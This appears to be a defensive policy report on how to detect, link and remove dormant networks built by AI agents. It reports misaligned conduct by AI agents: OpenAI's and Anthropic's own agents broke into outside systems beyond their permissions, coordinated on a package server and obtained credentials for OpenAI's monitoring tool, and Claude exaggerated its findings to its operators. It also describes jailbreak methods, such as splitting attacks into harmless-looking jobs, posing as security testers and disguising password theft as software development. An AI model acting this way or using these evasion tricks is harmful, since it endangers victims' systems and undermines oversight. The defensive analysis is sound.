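Changes to a cloud account are often more revealing than how heavily it is used. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account with an exposed access token. The intruder switched on AI services, installed software for accessing models, started new machines and requested a higher GPU quota. If the company had never run AI in that account, its staff would have had good reason to question any of these changes.

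### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest account of a model company discovering break-ins by agents. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. It calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

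People chose the targets. The group's software then divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. This worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic gives no date for the first break-in, so the dwell time is unknown.

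Anthropic estimated from the pace, number of requests and pattern of activity that agents did 80 to 90% of the group's tactical work. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no person could manage. The agents also took in far more data than they wrote, as one would expect if they were sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

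That share measures the labour, but people kept the main decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack on it and exploring the system behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated them and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

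Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its safety classifiers and began working on ways to detect such campaigns earlier.

Each victim could have found only the intrusion on its own network, but Anthropic could link the targets through the accounts used to attack them. A model provider that finds one heavily used account can therefore uncover much more of a hidden network than someone who finds one infected device.

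Banning the accounts did not remove the attackers' access to victims' systems. In one database theft that Anthropic describes, Claude created a new user account on the victim's system so that the group could return. Anthropic also found evidence that the operators had handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams could have continued without Claude, and Anthropic would not have seen them. For any access that remained, the warnings to victims therefore mattered more than the bans.

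### Agent swarms in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then, criminals, lone activists and other governments' spies were running attacks in a similar way, some with software that anyone can download.

One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. They used what Anthropic calls agent swarms, in which a lead agent divides work among many others running in parallel. The agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so they could resume where they had left off. A separate set of 13 agents collected public documents on a schedule, with no operator present.

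A Russian espionage operation came closer to doing the upkeep a hidden network needs. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its implants and rebuilt any that were detected. Scheduled jobs automatically renewed stolen access tokens, which let a program into an account without a password. Renewing a token takes very little work, but it usually involves the victim's login service, which may record it.

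Agents can gain many footholds quickly. In about 34 hours, agents working for affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies, all from one software supplier. Each set could have let the group into an account until the tokens expired or somebody cancelled them. The group wanted data to sell or use for extortion, so it had no reason to leave the tokens unused.

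Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, though it could have missed some. It says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its own findings that month in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), suspected criminals broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up agents there, using a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Their traffic looked legitimate to outsiders because it came from the victim's addresses.

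Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target as of September, but it had by November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, and that Google found such tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Providers are well placed to notice attackers who work this way, but their monitoring may not reliably show how often they would notice a more patient attacker.

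Google responds by disabling the accounts and projects it identifies, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). SecurityWeek expects attackers to adapt and carry on, as they always have.

### How much AI a waiting network needs

Model companies measure use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a network has 10,000 footholds and its operator pays $1 per million tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so the table also gives the cost at $10 per million. The last row assumes that one machine can process 1,000 tokens a second.

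| | Daily work on every foothold, 200,000 tokens each | Weekly check of every foothold, 20,000 tokens each | Implants alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 2 billion | 29 million | None |
| Daily cost at $1 per million | $2,000 | $29 | Nothing |
| Daily cost at $10 per million | $20,000 | $286 | Nothing |
| Machines needed | 23 | A third of one | None |

Using a model to work on every foothold daily would cost about $730,000 a year at the lower price, and few accounts that large could stay anonymous for long. Weekly checks would cost about $10,000 a year, which would not stand out to a company with thousands of business customers. An operator who relied on ordinary implants would not need a model while the network was idle.

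Breaking into devices takes more work than checking on them each week. If each foothold took 5 million tokens, including failed attempts, building the network would take 50 billion. Spread over two months, that is about 830 million tokens a day, or 29 times as many as the weekly checks would use. Providers, like other defenders, therefore have their best chance of detecting the network while it is growing.

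The network may have been dormant for six months before anyone finds the first compromised device. If the model company deleted its records after 30 days, it would have none left from the break-ins. If it still had them, investigators could give it the device's address or a piece of the implant's code. The company could then search for an account that had worked on that device and list the other devices the same account had attacked. Lee's leash is probably more useful for tracing a dormant network this way than for detecting one.

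Providers might get another chance to detect the network just before an attack. If agents went from weekly checks to daily work on every foothold, their token use would rise 70-fold. A provider that noticed the jump could have hours or days to respond, depending on how much planning the agents still had to do. If the operator had already prepared everything and only needed to send one order to the implants, token use would not jump.

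### Work split among several providers

An attacker can use models from several companies so that no single company handles the whole operation. Mitchell reports that one group linked to China used multiple models to write attack scripts, draft deceptive emails and fix errors.

Splitting an operation across providers does not always make the first discovery less likely. Suppose an operation sends 3,000 suspicious requests, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading a provider to review the account. With one provider, the chance of at least one review is about 95%. With five equally watchful providers receiving 600 requests each, it is still about 95%. But each provider has only about a 45% chance of reviewing an account, and its review would expose only a fifth of the operation.

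Splitting work across providers helps an attacker more when detection relies on patterns that appear only across many requests. GTG-1002's individual jobs looked harmless, and its sustained activity led to its detection. If the group had spread the same jobs evenly over five providers, each would have seen a fifth of the activity. Providers also differ in how closely they monitor use, so an attacker could send the most suspicious work to the one that monitors least.

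Lists of known techniques are unlikely to solve this problem. Anthropic analysed 13,873 observations of malicious activity and matched all of them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do. But the catalogue had no entries for an agent running a whole attack or changing course in real time, the behaviours that set the most dangerous attackers apart. A provider that handles a fifth of an attack's work might recognise the techniques but miss the coordination. To detect the coordination, companies would have to compare suspicious accounts, for example through the exchanges that already share security alerts.

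### Open-weight models

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has described a number of cases in which attackers switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards, Sabin reports. The safeguards denied these attackers a stronger model, but Anthropic could no longer see what they did next. A provider that bans an intruder's account at once may therefore never learn where the footholds are, but the intruder may do more damage if the provider keeps watching.

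Open-weight models are not far behind the leading commercial ones. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with two leading American models, the first of which was released about two months before it. Kimi did about as well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. Checking that a foothold still works is much easier than making one. An operator could therefore use a leading commercial model for the break-ins and an open-weight model to check the footholds afterwards, so the commercial provider would have records only of the break-ins.

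The operator still needs a computer to run the model. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508, an espionage group that Google links to China, seems to have run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The model company had no prompts to examine, and the cloud company would have seen only a known customer's account using more computing power. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as saying the group is also researching how to use open models locally.

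If the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, neither kind of provider has anything to find. In the example above, one machine running eight hours a day could check all 10,000 footholds every week. A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily buy such a machine, so Lee's leash would hardly restrain such an attacker while the network waited. Agents acting without a human sponsor would find it harder to get one.

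### Stolen computing power

API keys are the easiest thing to steal. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran attacks for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. One of the ShinyHunters operators used a stolen key for about three weeks. In these cases, the attackers took the keys from Anthropic's customers rather than breaking into Anthropic.

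When an attacker uses a stolen key, the charges and the suspicion fall on the key's owner. The owner may notice unexpected charges, but a waiting network would add very little to the bill. Weekly checks cost $29 a day, which is $2.90 a day per key when spread over ten keys. Owners can make theft less useful by setting a spending limit for each key, restricting which addresses may use it, and cancelling keys they no longer need. Attackers clearly want AI accounts, since Mitchell reports that their average black-market prices more than doubled in 2026.

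Some attackers look for models that their owners have left open to the internet. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that the security company Symantec caught in a honeypot during the summer and disclosed in October. The honeypot imitated an unprotected AI service. When the agent tried to use the honeypot as its model, it sent its full instructions, which Symantec recorded.

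The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They listed about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, exploiting common web software, stealing databases and passwords, and managing botnets. The agent could also reinfect systems after a clean-up. It was meant to run on other people's models, so that the victims paid for the computing power and no AI company could ban the operator's account. The instructions presented password theft as ordinary software development to get past the models' safeguards.

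Symantec's honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so the finding shows what the agent was designed to do but not how often it succeeded. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but those figures cover everyone who contacted it.

Agents that borrow strangers' models have to send their plans to machines they know little about, and defenders can take advantage of this by running decoys. If 1% of the exposed models on the internet were decoys and an agent picked models at random, it would have about a 63% chance of revealing its instructions to a defender after using 100 of them. Careful attackers might lower that chance by testing a model before trusting it. But one recorded set of instructions could reveal the command channel and lead investigators to compromised devices that have been silent for months.

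The owners of exposed models could also help by checking whether outsiders can reach those models. Many of them run on a company's own server, where no model provider monitors their use and the owner may not record the prompts.

### The providers' own agents

AI companies can see the most when the agents are their own. They know who started each agent, can keep a complete transcript, and can switch off the machines. In 2026, they had this information but were slow to use it.

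At OpenAI, the tests ended about 54 days after the agents' message board was first seen. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest break-in by one of its agents. Other organisations may have to wait even longer to learn of such incidents. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had reportedly known about one incident for quite a while before the press reported it.

Providers could apply some simple rules without reading every transcript, which would be slow even with AI. Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access during the tests, so an automatic list of outside connections would probably have exposed the break-ins within a day. OpenAI's case was harder because its agents were allowed to use the package server that became their message board, but a rule that an alert stops testing until somebody explains it would have paused the tests in June.

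Providers also need a separate copy of their logs that their agents cannot change, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

### Identity checks, monitoring and privacy

Banning an attacker does little good if they can open a new account the same day. Model and cloud companies could require proof of identity, as banks do. This would stop some casual misuse, make bans harder to evade, and give investigators a name to start from.

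Organised attackers already get past identity checks on other services. One Russian-speaking criminal described by Anthropic automated sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, defeated their identity checks and stored the approved accounts for later. The criminal also tricked real people into completing identity checks, then took over the verified sessions. Attackers can also avoid the checks by using an API key stolen from a customer who has already passed them. Identity checks also shut out honest customers who lack the right documents, and the collected documents would be worth stealing.

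Checking only customers who rent hundreds of processors would miss a network that needs a third of one machine. It would make more sense for providers to ask for proof of permission when an account's agents start trying to break into systems. Professional testers could show their clients' written permission, though attackers could forge it.

Monitoring every account produces false alarms that staff have to review. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 10 of which belong to people building hidden networks. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other accounts would produce about 1,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, which is manageable for a large company. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 in 100, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people.

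With each false alarm, a stranger may also read an innocent customer's prompts, which can contain medical details or trade secrets. Keeping prompts for a year would help investigators trace an old foothold, but it would also make any theft from the provider more damaging. The provider could instead delete most text quickly and keep a smaller record of which accounts' agents contacted which outside systems. Investigators could then check whether any agent had worked on a particular device, without being able to read everything the agent's user wrote. The record would still be sensitive, and some tool calls would not identify the device clearly enough to be useful.

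Strict monitoring may also drive attackers, and some privacy-minded customers, to open-weight models. Cloud companies can reduce this shift by using checks that do not require reading prompts. When an account that has never run AI first requests graphics hardware, the company could confirm the request with the owner by phone or another contact method already on file. This check would delay an honest customer by a few minutes and would be hard for an intruder with a stolen access token to pass.

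## Connecting separate reports into one case

A hidden network may first appear as a few unexplained events in unrelated organisations. For example, a water company finds an administrator account that nobody there created. A hospital finds a small program that contacts an unfamiliar server once a week, and an internet provider notices a few hundred customers' routers contacting the same server. Each event could have an innocent explanation. Somebody with all three reports could immediately connect the hospital to the routers through the shared server, but would need more evidence to include the water company, such as a login from one of those routers.

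### What can connect two events

A feature shared by two events is stronger evidence of a common intruder when unrelated events rarely share it. Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the same intruder caused two events. If both intrusions came from the same large cloud company, and a fifth of all intrusions do, the odds rise about fivefold, to 1 to 2,000. If instead both implants contain the same secret key, which unrelated implants might share once in a million cases, the odds rise to about 100 to 1 in favour.

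Several weak links between two reports can together raise the odds that they belong to the same case. Three links that each multiply the odds by five would raise them from 1:10,000 to 1:80, but only if the links have separate causes. Two intruders who rent the same hacking service may share a cloud company, a programming language and a daily schedule without any common plan.

| Link | Why unrelated events might share it | If agents write fresh code for each target |
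|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Many customers use the same clouds and proxies | Survives if the devices share a command server |
| Secret keys | Somebody published or stole the key | Survives unless each device gets its own |
| Code | Both intruders copied or bought it | Mostly lost |
| Timing | Many intruders exploit a newly published flaw at once | Survives unless the agents stagger their work |
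| Choice of targets | Some targets attract everyone | Survives if the targets serve one purpose |
| Stolen credentials | Several intruders bought the same password | Survives if the agents reuse them |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues rank indicators by how hard an agent would find them to change. File fingerprints and internet addresses come last because an agent can replace them quickly. They prioritize an intruder's methods and the tools an agent uses, since only a few tools may suit a given job. They also cite CrowdStrike, a security firm, which found that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware, leaving analysts no malicious file to compare.

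This ranking is better for detecting intruders than for connecting their intrusions. If an attack requires a copy of the password database, every intruder who uses it has to make that copy, so finding the same theft in two reports is poor evidence that one intruder was behind both. A feature that links intrusions well has to be rare as well as hard to change. Analysts should probably look first for what agents have to share even when their code differs, such as a command channel.

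### Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame

The best-known case of linking reports by code involves three spying and sabotage programs. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, was discovered in June 2010. Duqu, which stole information, followed in September 2011, and Flame, a much larger spying program, followed in May 2012.

One of Duqu's components closely resembled part of Stuxnet, so the two were easy to connect. Analysts soon concluded that Duqu's developers had access to Stuxnet's source code. Flame had a very different design, so Kaspersky, the Russian security company that helped discover it, at first thought a separate team had written it.

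Two weeks later, Kaspersky found the link in an early version of Stuxnet from 2009. That version contained a module for spreading through USB sticks, and much of the module's code matched Flame's. Stuxnet's developers had removed the module from the 2010 versions, which had received most of the attention.

Kaspersky had missed an earlier chance to connect Flame with Stuxnet. In October 2010, its automatic system labelled a new sample as a Stuxnet variant. The company's analysts saw no resemblance, decided the system was wrong and renamed the sample. They found it again in 2012, when they searched their archive for relatives of Flame. The original label had reflected a real connection, but nobody could explain it until Flame was discovered.

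The code shared by Stuxnet and Flame shows that the people behind them cooperated at least once, but not that one controller ran both or that shutting down one would have affected the other. Defenders who want to remove a whole network need evidence of common control, such as a shared command server. If AI agents had written each program from scratch, the two might never have had a module in common.

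### Joining too much, or too little

Intruders can also fake a link between attacks. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. A hidden record of the tools used to build it matched the record in earlier North Korean malware. Kaspersky found that this record did not fit the rest of the program, so somebody had probably copied it in to mislead investigators. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

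False links also arise by chance, and their number grows quickly with the number of reports. A collection of 1,000 reports contains 499,500 pairs. Suppose all the reports are unrelated, but software links any two that share a certain feature. If 1 in 10,000 pairs share it, the software makes about 50 false links, mostly between isolated pairs that analysts can check. If 1 in 500 pairs share it, the software makes about 1,000 false links, which form chains that join around 800 of the 1,000 reports into a single false case.

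A stricter rule prevents this but splits real networks. Suppose a network has caused 20 events, and any two have a 30% chance of sharing a visible link. If analysts require only one link, almost every event will connect to at least one other. If they require two independent links, each with a 30% chance, only 9% of pairs qualify and about three of the 20 events connect to nothing. If newly written code cuts the chance of a single link to 5%, seven or eight events connect to nothing even when analysts require only one.

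When analysts mistakenly combine two networks into one case, contradictions in the evidence usually reveal the error. Analysts can check for this by setting aside each link in turn and seeing whether the remaining evidence still supports a single case. If defenders shut down a command server and half of the supposed network keeps operating through a different one, there may have been two networks. The opposite error, splitting one network into two cases, becomes apparent when the same stolen password appears in both case files or when a single shutdown silences devices in both.

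### How outsiders connected OpenAI's agents

RubyGems, the public library from which Ruby programmers install software, suspended new sign-ups in May 2026 during a flood of malicious packages. The attack remained unexplained until September, when three of the researchers who had reported the agents on the German wiki attributed it to OpenAI's agents.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) lists the evidence linking the packages to OpenAI. Many had "oai" in their names, author fields or email addresses, and their code appeared to be written by a language model. The packages also used similar tricks to fetch files like those sought by the wiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. Willison found the similarity to the wiki agents most convincing, which seems right, since anyone can put "oai" in a name and many programmers use AI.

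It is still unclear which packages belong to this case. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports more than 2,000. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security vendor Mend, reports tens of thousands, from thousands of accounts. Mend may have included unrelated spam, or the researchers may have identified only part of the agents' work.

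One case may also have been wrongly split into two. In May, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) described a campaign called GemStuffer, in which hundreds of RubyGems packages collected pages from UK government sites. The packages attributed to OpenAI's agents did the same, so GemStuffer could be another name for some of them.

Evidence from the wiki was also uneven. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses, but Azure has many customers. The timing was more specific, since Fortune reports that activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site.

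On other sites, researchers could compare the agents' assignments. Fortune describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which agents collaborated on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Few unrelated visitors would be working on that question. Analysts could not use this method on a dormant network because they would have no tasks to compare.

### Who shares reports today

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), whose members warn one another of attacks. The finance ISAC includes institutions from more than 70 countries, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The ISAC for North American electricity companies runs a programme called CRISP, which covers about 70% of the market. Sensors at participating companies send network records to central analysts in near real time. National agencies, such as CISA in the United States, collect reports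 within their own countries and publish warnings.

A hidden network can cross both kinds of boundary. The US government recognises 16 critical sectors, and home routers belong to none of them. If four organisations in randomly chosen sectors each report a foothold only to their own sector's exchange, there is about a one in three chance that at least two reports reach the same exchange.

Companies have so far improvised much of how they share information about agents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement, but The National (2026) could not establish in July whether OpenAI had told American agencies. Hugging Face also briefed 650 heads of security, according to *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*.

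In August, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, was drafting a more formal arrangement called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records. The draft calls for AI developers, cloud companies, researchers and critical infrastructure operators to take part, so SAFE could connect reports that now go to separate exchanges.

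### Whether anyone must report a dormant foothold

New laws require some companies to report incidents, but mostly after serious harm.

| Law | Who must report | Events covered | Deadline | Dormant foothold on a stranger's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's files, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Not by itself |
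| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Largely the same events | 72 hours | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | Probably not before it causes harm |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health | Incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report | No, though one in the organisation's own systems might count |
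| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Flaws that intruders are actively exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report | The flaw, but not each foothold |

A voluntary code under the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. An agent's break-ins at many companies might qualify, but a single idle implant probably would not.

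If a researcher noticed a beacon from the dental practice's old router, none of these laws would require the researcher to report it, and the practice is probably too small for NIS2 to cover. If an AI developer learned from its logs that one of its agents had planted the implant, California would require a report only if the incident also met one of the conditions in the table, such as the agent deceiving the developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. Analysts looking for a network before it acts will therefore depend mainly on voluntary reports.

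### OpenAI's notices of September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began searching its records for other organisations its agents had affected. By mid-September, it had found about two dozen incidents, according to Reuters reporting cited in Duprey's *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet'* (2026). By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

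OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its systems, according to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. In doubtful cases, it aims to send one anyway. The company sorts the cases into five groups:

- bypassing access controls
- using exposed credentials
- injecting queries or commands
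- getting into the internal workings of running software
- posting on other people's websites

A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent compromised a system or read private data, so 100 notices are not evidence of 100 break-ins.

These criteria are broader than the reporting laws. They would cover a dormant foothold that had done no harm, if the agent had bypassed security controls to create it. But OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritising its review by the type and severity of the effect on others (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Its investigators could therefore leave a dormant foothold until near the end.

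The notices were also slow. Zahn reports that agents accessed Australian government websites in June, OpenAI's review found this in mid-August, and the agencies learned of it between September 10 and 24. In the roughly four to six weeks between discovery and notice, the agencies could not look for anything the agents had left behind. OpenAI described unauthorised access to the sites of four government bodies, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports confirmed unauthorised access only to a Medicare statistics portal.

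Outsiders found some cases before OpenAI disclosed them. RubyGems had reportedly heard nothing from OpenAI before the September report. Willison concludes that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and did not tell RubyGems. OpenAI was still investigating the claim on September 15, according to Kovacs's *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026).

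Two days later, OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Within a week, researchers had described further undisclosed attacks, including one on the University of New Mexico, according to Nolan (2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*).

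The delays may be partly due to how OpenAI classified such behaviour. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications. A maintainer cleaning up strange packages is unlikely to look there for an explanation. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day.

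### A common alert format and an exchange

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for alerts about attacks by agents. They found that current alerts often name a product, such as Gemini or Claude Code, without the model version, and seldom include specific indicators. Companies also cite figures such as "80 to 90% automated" without explaining how they measured them.

A standard alert would identify the exact model, the software that coordinated the agents and the degree of automation. It would also describe the intruder's methods and tools, and be readable by both people and programs. Companies could then compare their alerts automatically, which is hard to do with reports written as prose.

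One proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), which would combine records from model companies, cloud companies and other providers. It would collect signals, send warnings and eventually coordinate action. ACE would aim to protect the public, whereas an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) mainly protects its members. The paper proposing ACE cites a study in which splitting a malicious programming task between two models raised the success rate to 43%, from 3% for either model alone. Each company would have seen only part of the task.

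The closest precedent is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight fraud and scams. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisation receiving them. This shows that large competitors will share data. But scam signals may be easier to use, because a single fraudulent web address is worth blocking, while a trace of a hidden network may be meaningless until somebody finds a matching trace.

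An ACE would also miss agents that run open-weight models on private machines, unless victims sent it reports. This is one reason Mittelsteadt and colleagues want it to exchange information with ISACs and national agencies. Agent identifiers would help it connect visits by law-abiding agents.

### AI that sorts alerts

More sharing would produce more alerts, and security teams already leave most of theirs unreviewed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study that found security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and did not review 67% of them. They propose using AI to discard false alarms and rank the rest.

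The early results are good, but they come mostly from tests. In a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45 to 61% faster than those without it, and more accurately. In a simulated exercise with an AI assistant called CyberAlly, the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and half as many alerts needed human review.

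If the average security centre halved its alerts in this way, about 2,240 a day would remain. Staff now review about 1,480 a day, so they could cover two-thirds of the alerts instead of one-third. This is a gain only if the discarded half contains no intrusions.

Sorting alerts can also destroy links between reports. Suppose ten organisations each have one faint trace of the same network, giving 45 possible links between pairs of organisations. If each organisation's AI independently discards half of its alerts, only about 11 of those links survive on average. Organisations should keep discarded alerts where an exchange can still search them, because an alert that looks harmless in one organisation may matter when nine others have the same one.

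The AI might try to keep the number of alerts low even when that makes it less accurate, or follow instructions that an intruder has hidden in a log. In the CyberAlly exercise, analysts at first checked every output and let the system handle routine decisions only after it had proved reliable.

OpenAI's review of its agents' records involves sorting on a much larger scale. Zahn reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes and uses roughly 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, AI examines the results in three passes before human investigators look at individual cases. OpenAI could measure how many cases this process misses by hiding known examples among the records.

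### Reasons not to share

Companies worry about liability because sharing customers' prompts or network records may break privacy law, and cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust questions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to uncertainty over the future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main American law on such sharing. Legal protection for companies that share in good faith would help, as long as it did not also excuse them for the original breach.

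Secrecy is also a reasonable concern, but members of an exchange don't need to share their raw data. Each member could submit scrambled versions of its indicators and learn only which ones match another member's. Ordinary scrambling is too weak because the older type of internet address (IPv4) has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could scramble them all and compare the results with the submitted entries. Stronger cryptographic methods can compare two lists without revealing the entries that don't match. But newly written code produces few exact matches, so analysts may still have to exchange fuller descriptions of what an intruder did.

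The exchange could also leak information to the attacker. Agents can read public alerts and change their methods, and an intruder inside the exchange would learn what defenders had found. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that a smaller, more trusted group of members handle sensitive work. That group could hold back details while defenders decide whether to act or keep watching, but every organisation outside it would remain exposed in the meantime.

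### Testing the system with planted traces

Defenders could test whether these arrangements work by planting harmless, matching traces in several organisations and seeing whether anyone connects them. Twelve organisations in different sectors and countries might take part, with only a few people in each knowing about the test. An independent referee would keep a list of the traces, each of which would have an end date and no function other than to be found.

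The organisers could plant several sets:

- The same harmless program in every organisation, contacting the same test server.
- A different program in each organisation, but with the same server.
- Different programs and servers, with logins from the same test account.
- Unrelated traces that share only something common, such as a cloud company.

Comparing the first three sets would show which links remain when the code is new. The last would show how often analysts link unrelated events. For each set, the referee would record when someone first noticed a trace, when a report left the organisation, when someone connected two reports and when the other participants received a warning. Long gaps between these dates would show where the system is failing.

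Suppose each of the 12 organisations has a 30% chance of noticing its trace within three months, and half of those that notice it tell the exchange. The chance that the exchange receives at least two reports, the minimum needed to connect them, is about 56%. If nine in ten of those that noticed told the exchange, the chance would be about 88%, even with no improvement in detection. Encouraging staff to report small things they cannot explain may therefore be one of the cheapest ways to find a hidden network.

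A few trials would give only a rough estimate of how often analysts connect related reports. If nobody connected the reports in any of five similar sets, the true chance of a connection could still be as high as 45%. The organisers would have to repeat the exercise with new traces each time, because analysts who knew what the earlier ones looked like would find similar ones too easily.

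## Removing the network before it acts

Defenders who have found part of a hidden network can remove that part or keep watching to find the rest. Either choice could let the network attack before they have removed all of it, because removing part of it alerts the controller and waiting gives the controller more time to use it.

### Act now or keep watching

Controllers can notice a removal quickly. On December 6, 2023, the FBI obtained its first warrant to clean up the KV botnet, the hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its connections. The operators were rebuilding it by December 8, according to Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet*. Over four days they contacted about 3,000 devices, although the botnet had averaged a little over 100 exploited devices a month. They were trying to recover their relays, but if they had been saving the routers for an attack, they could have launched it with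 those the FBI had not yet reached. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that Raptor Train's operators also noticed the operation against them in 2024 and tried to stop it, but failed.

Watching a network before removing it may also harm people who know nothing about the investigation. Investigators found a command server of Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of TV boxes, in December 2025 and seized the botnet's infrastructure in March 2026. Peterson (2026), who led the American investigation, alleges in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* that the operator arranged a false emergency call in February that sent police to the home of a student who had published research on the botnet.

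Suppose a network has 10,000 footholds and defenders know about 2,000. Each week of watching reveals a tenth of those still unknown. Each week there is also some chance that the network attacks, because its controller either is ready or has noticed the investigators.

| Weeks of watching | Footholds known | Chance of an attack by then, at 3% a week | At 10% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 0% |
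| 4 | 4,800 | 11% | 34% |
| 8 | 6,600 | 22% | 57% |
| 14 | 8,200 | 35% | 77% |
| 26 | 9,500 | 55% | 94% |

If every foothold removed reduces the harm by the same amount, defenders do best to act after about 12 weeks at the lower risk and about 4 weeks at the higher. If 2,000 footholds are enough for a serious attack, removing the network before week 14 still leaves the controller with enough to carry it out. By week 14, the chance that the attack has already happened is 35% at the lower risk and 77% at the higher. Nobody will know these figures in a real case, but investigators can at least ask how many footholds the attack would need.

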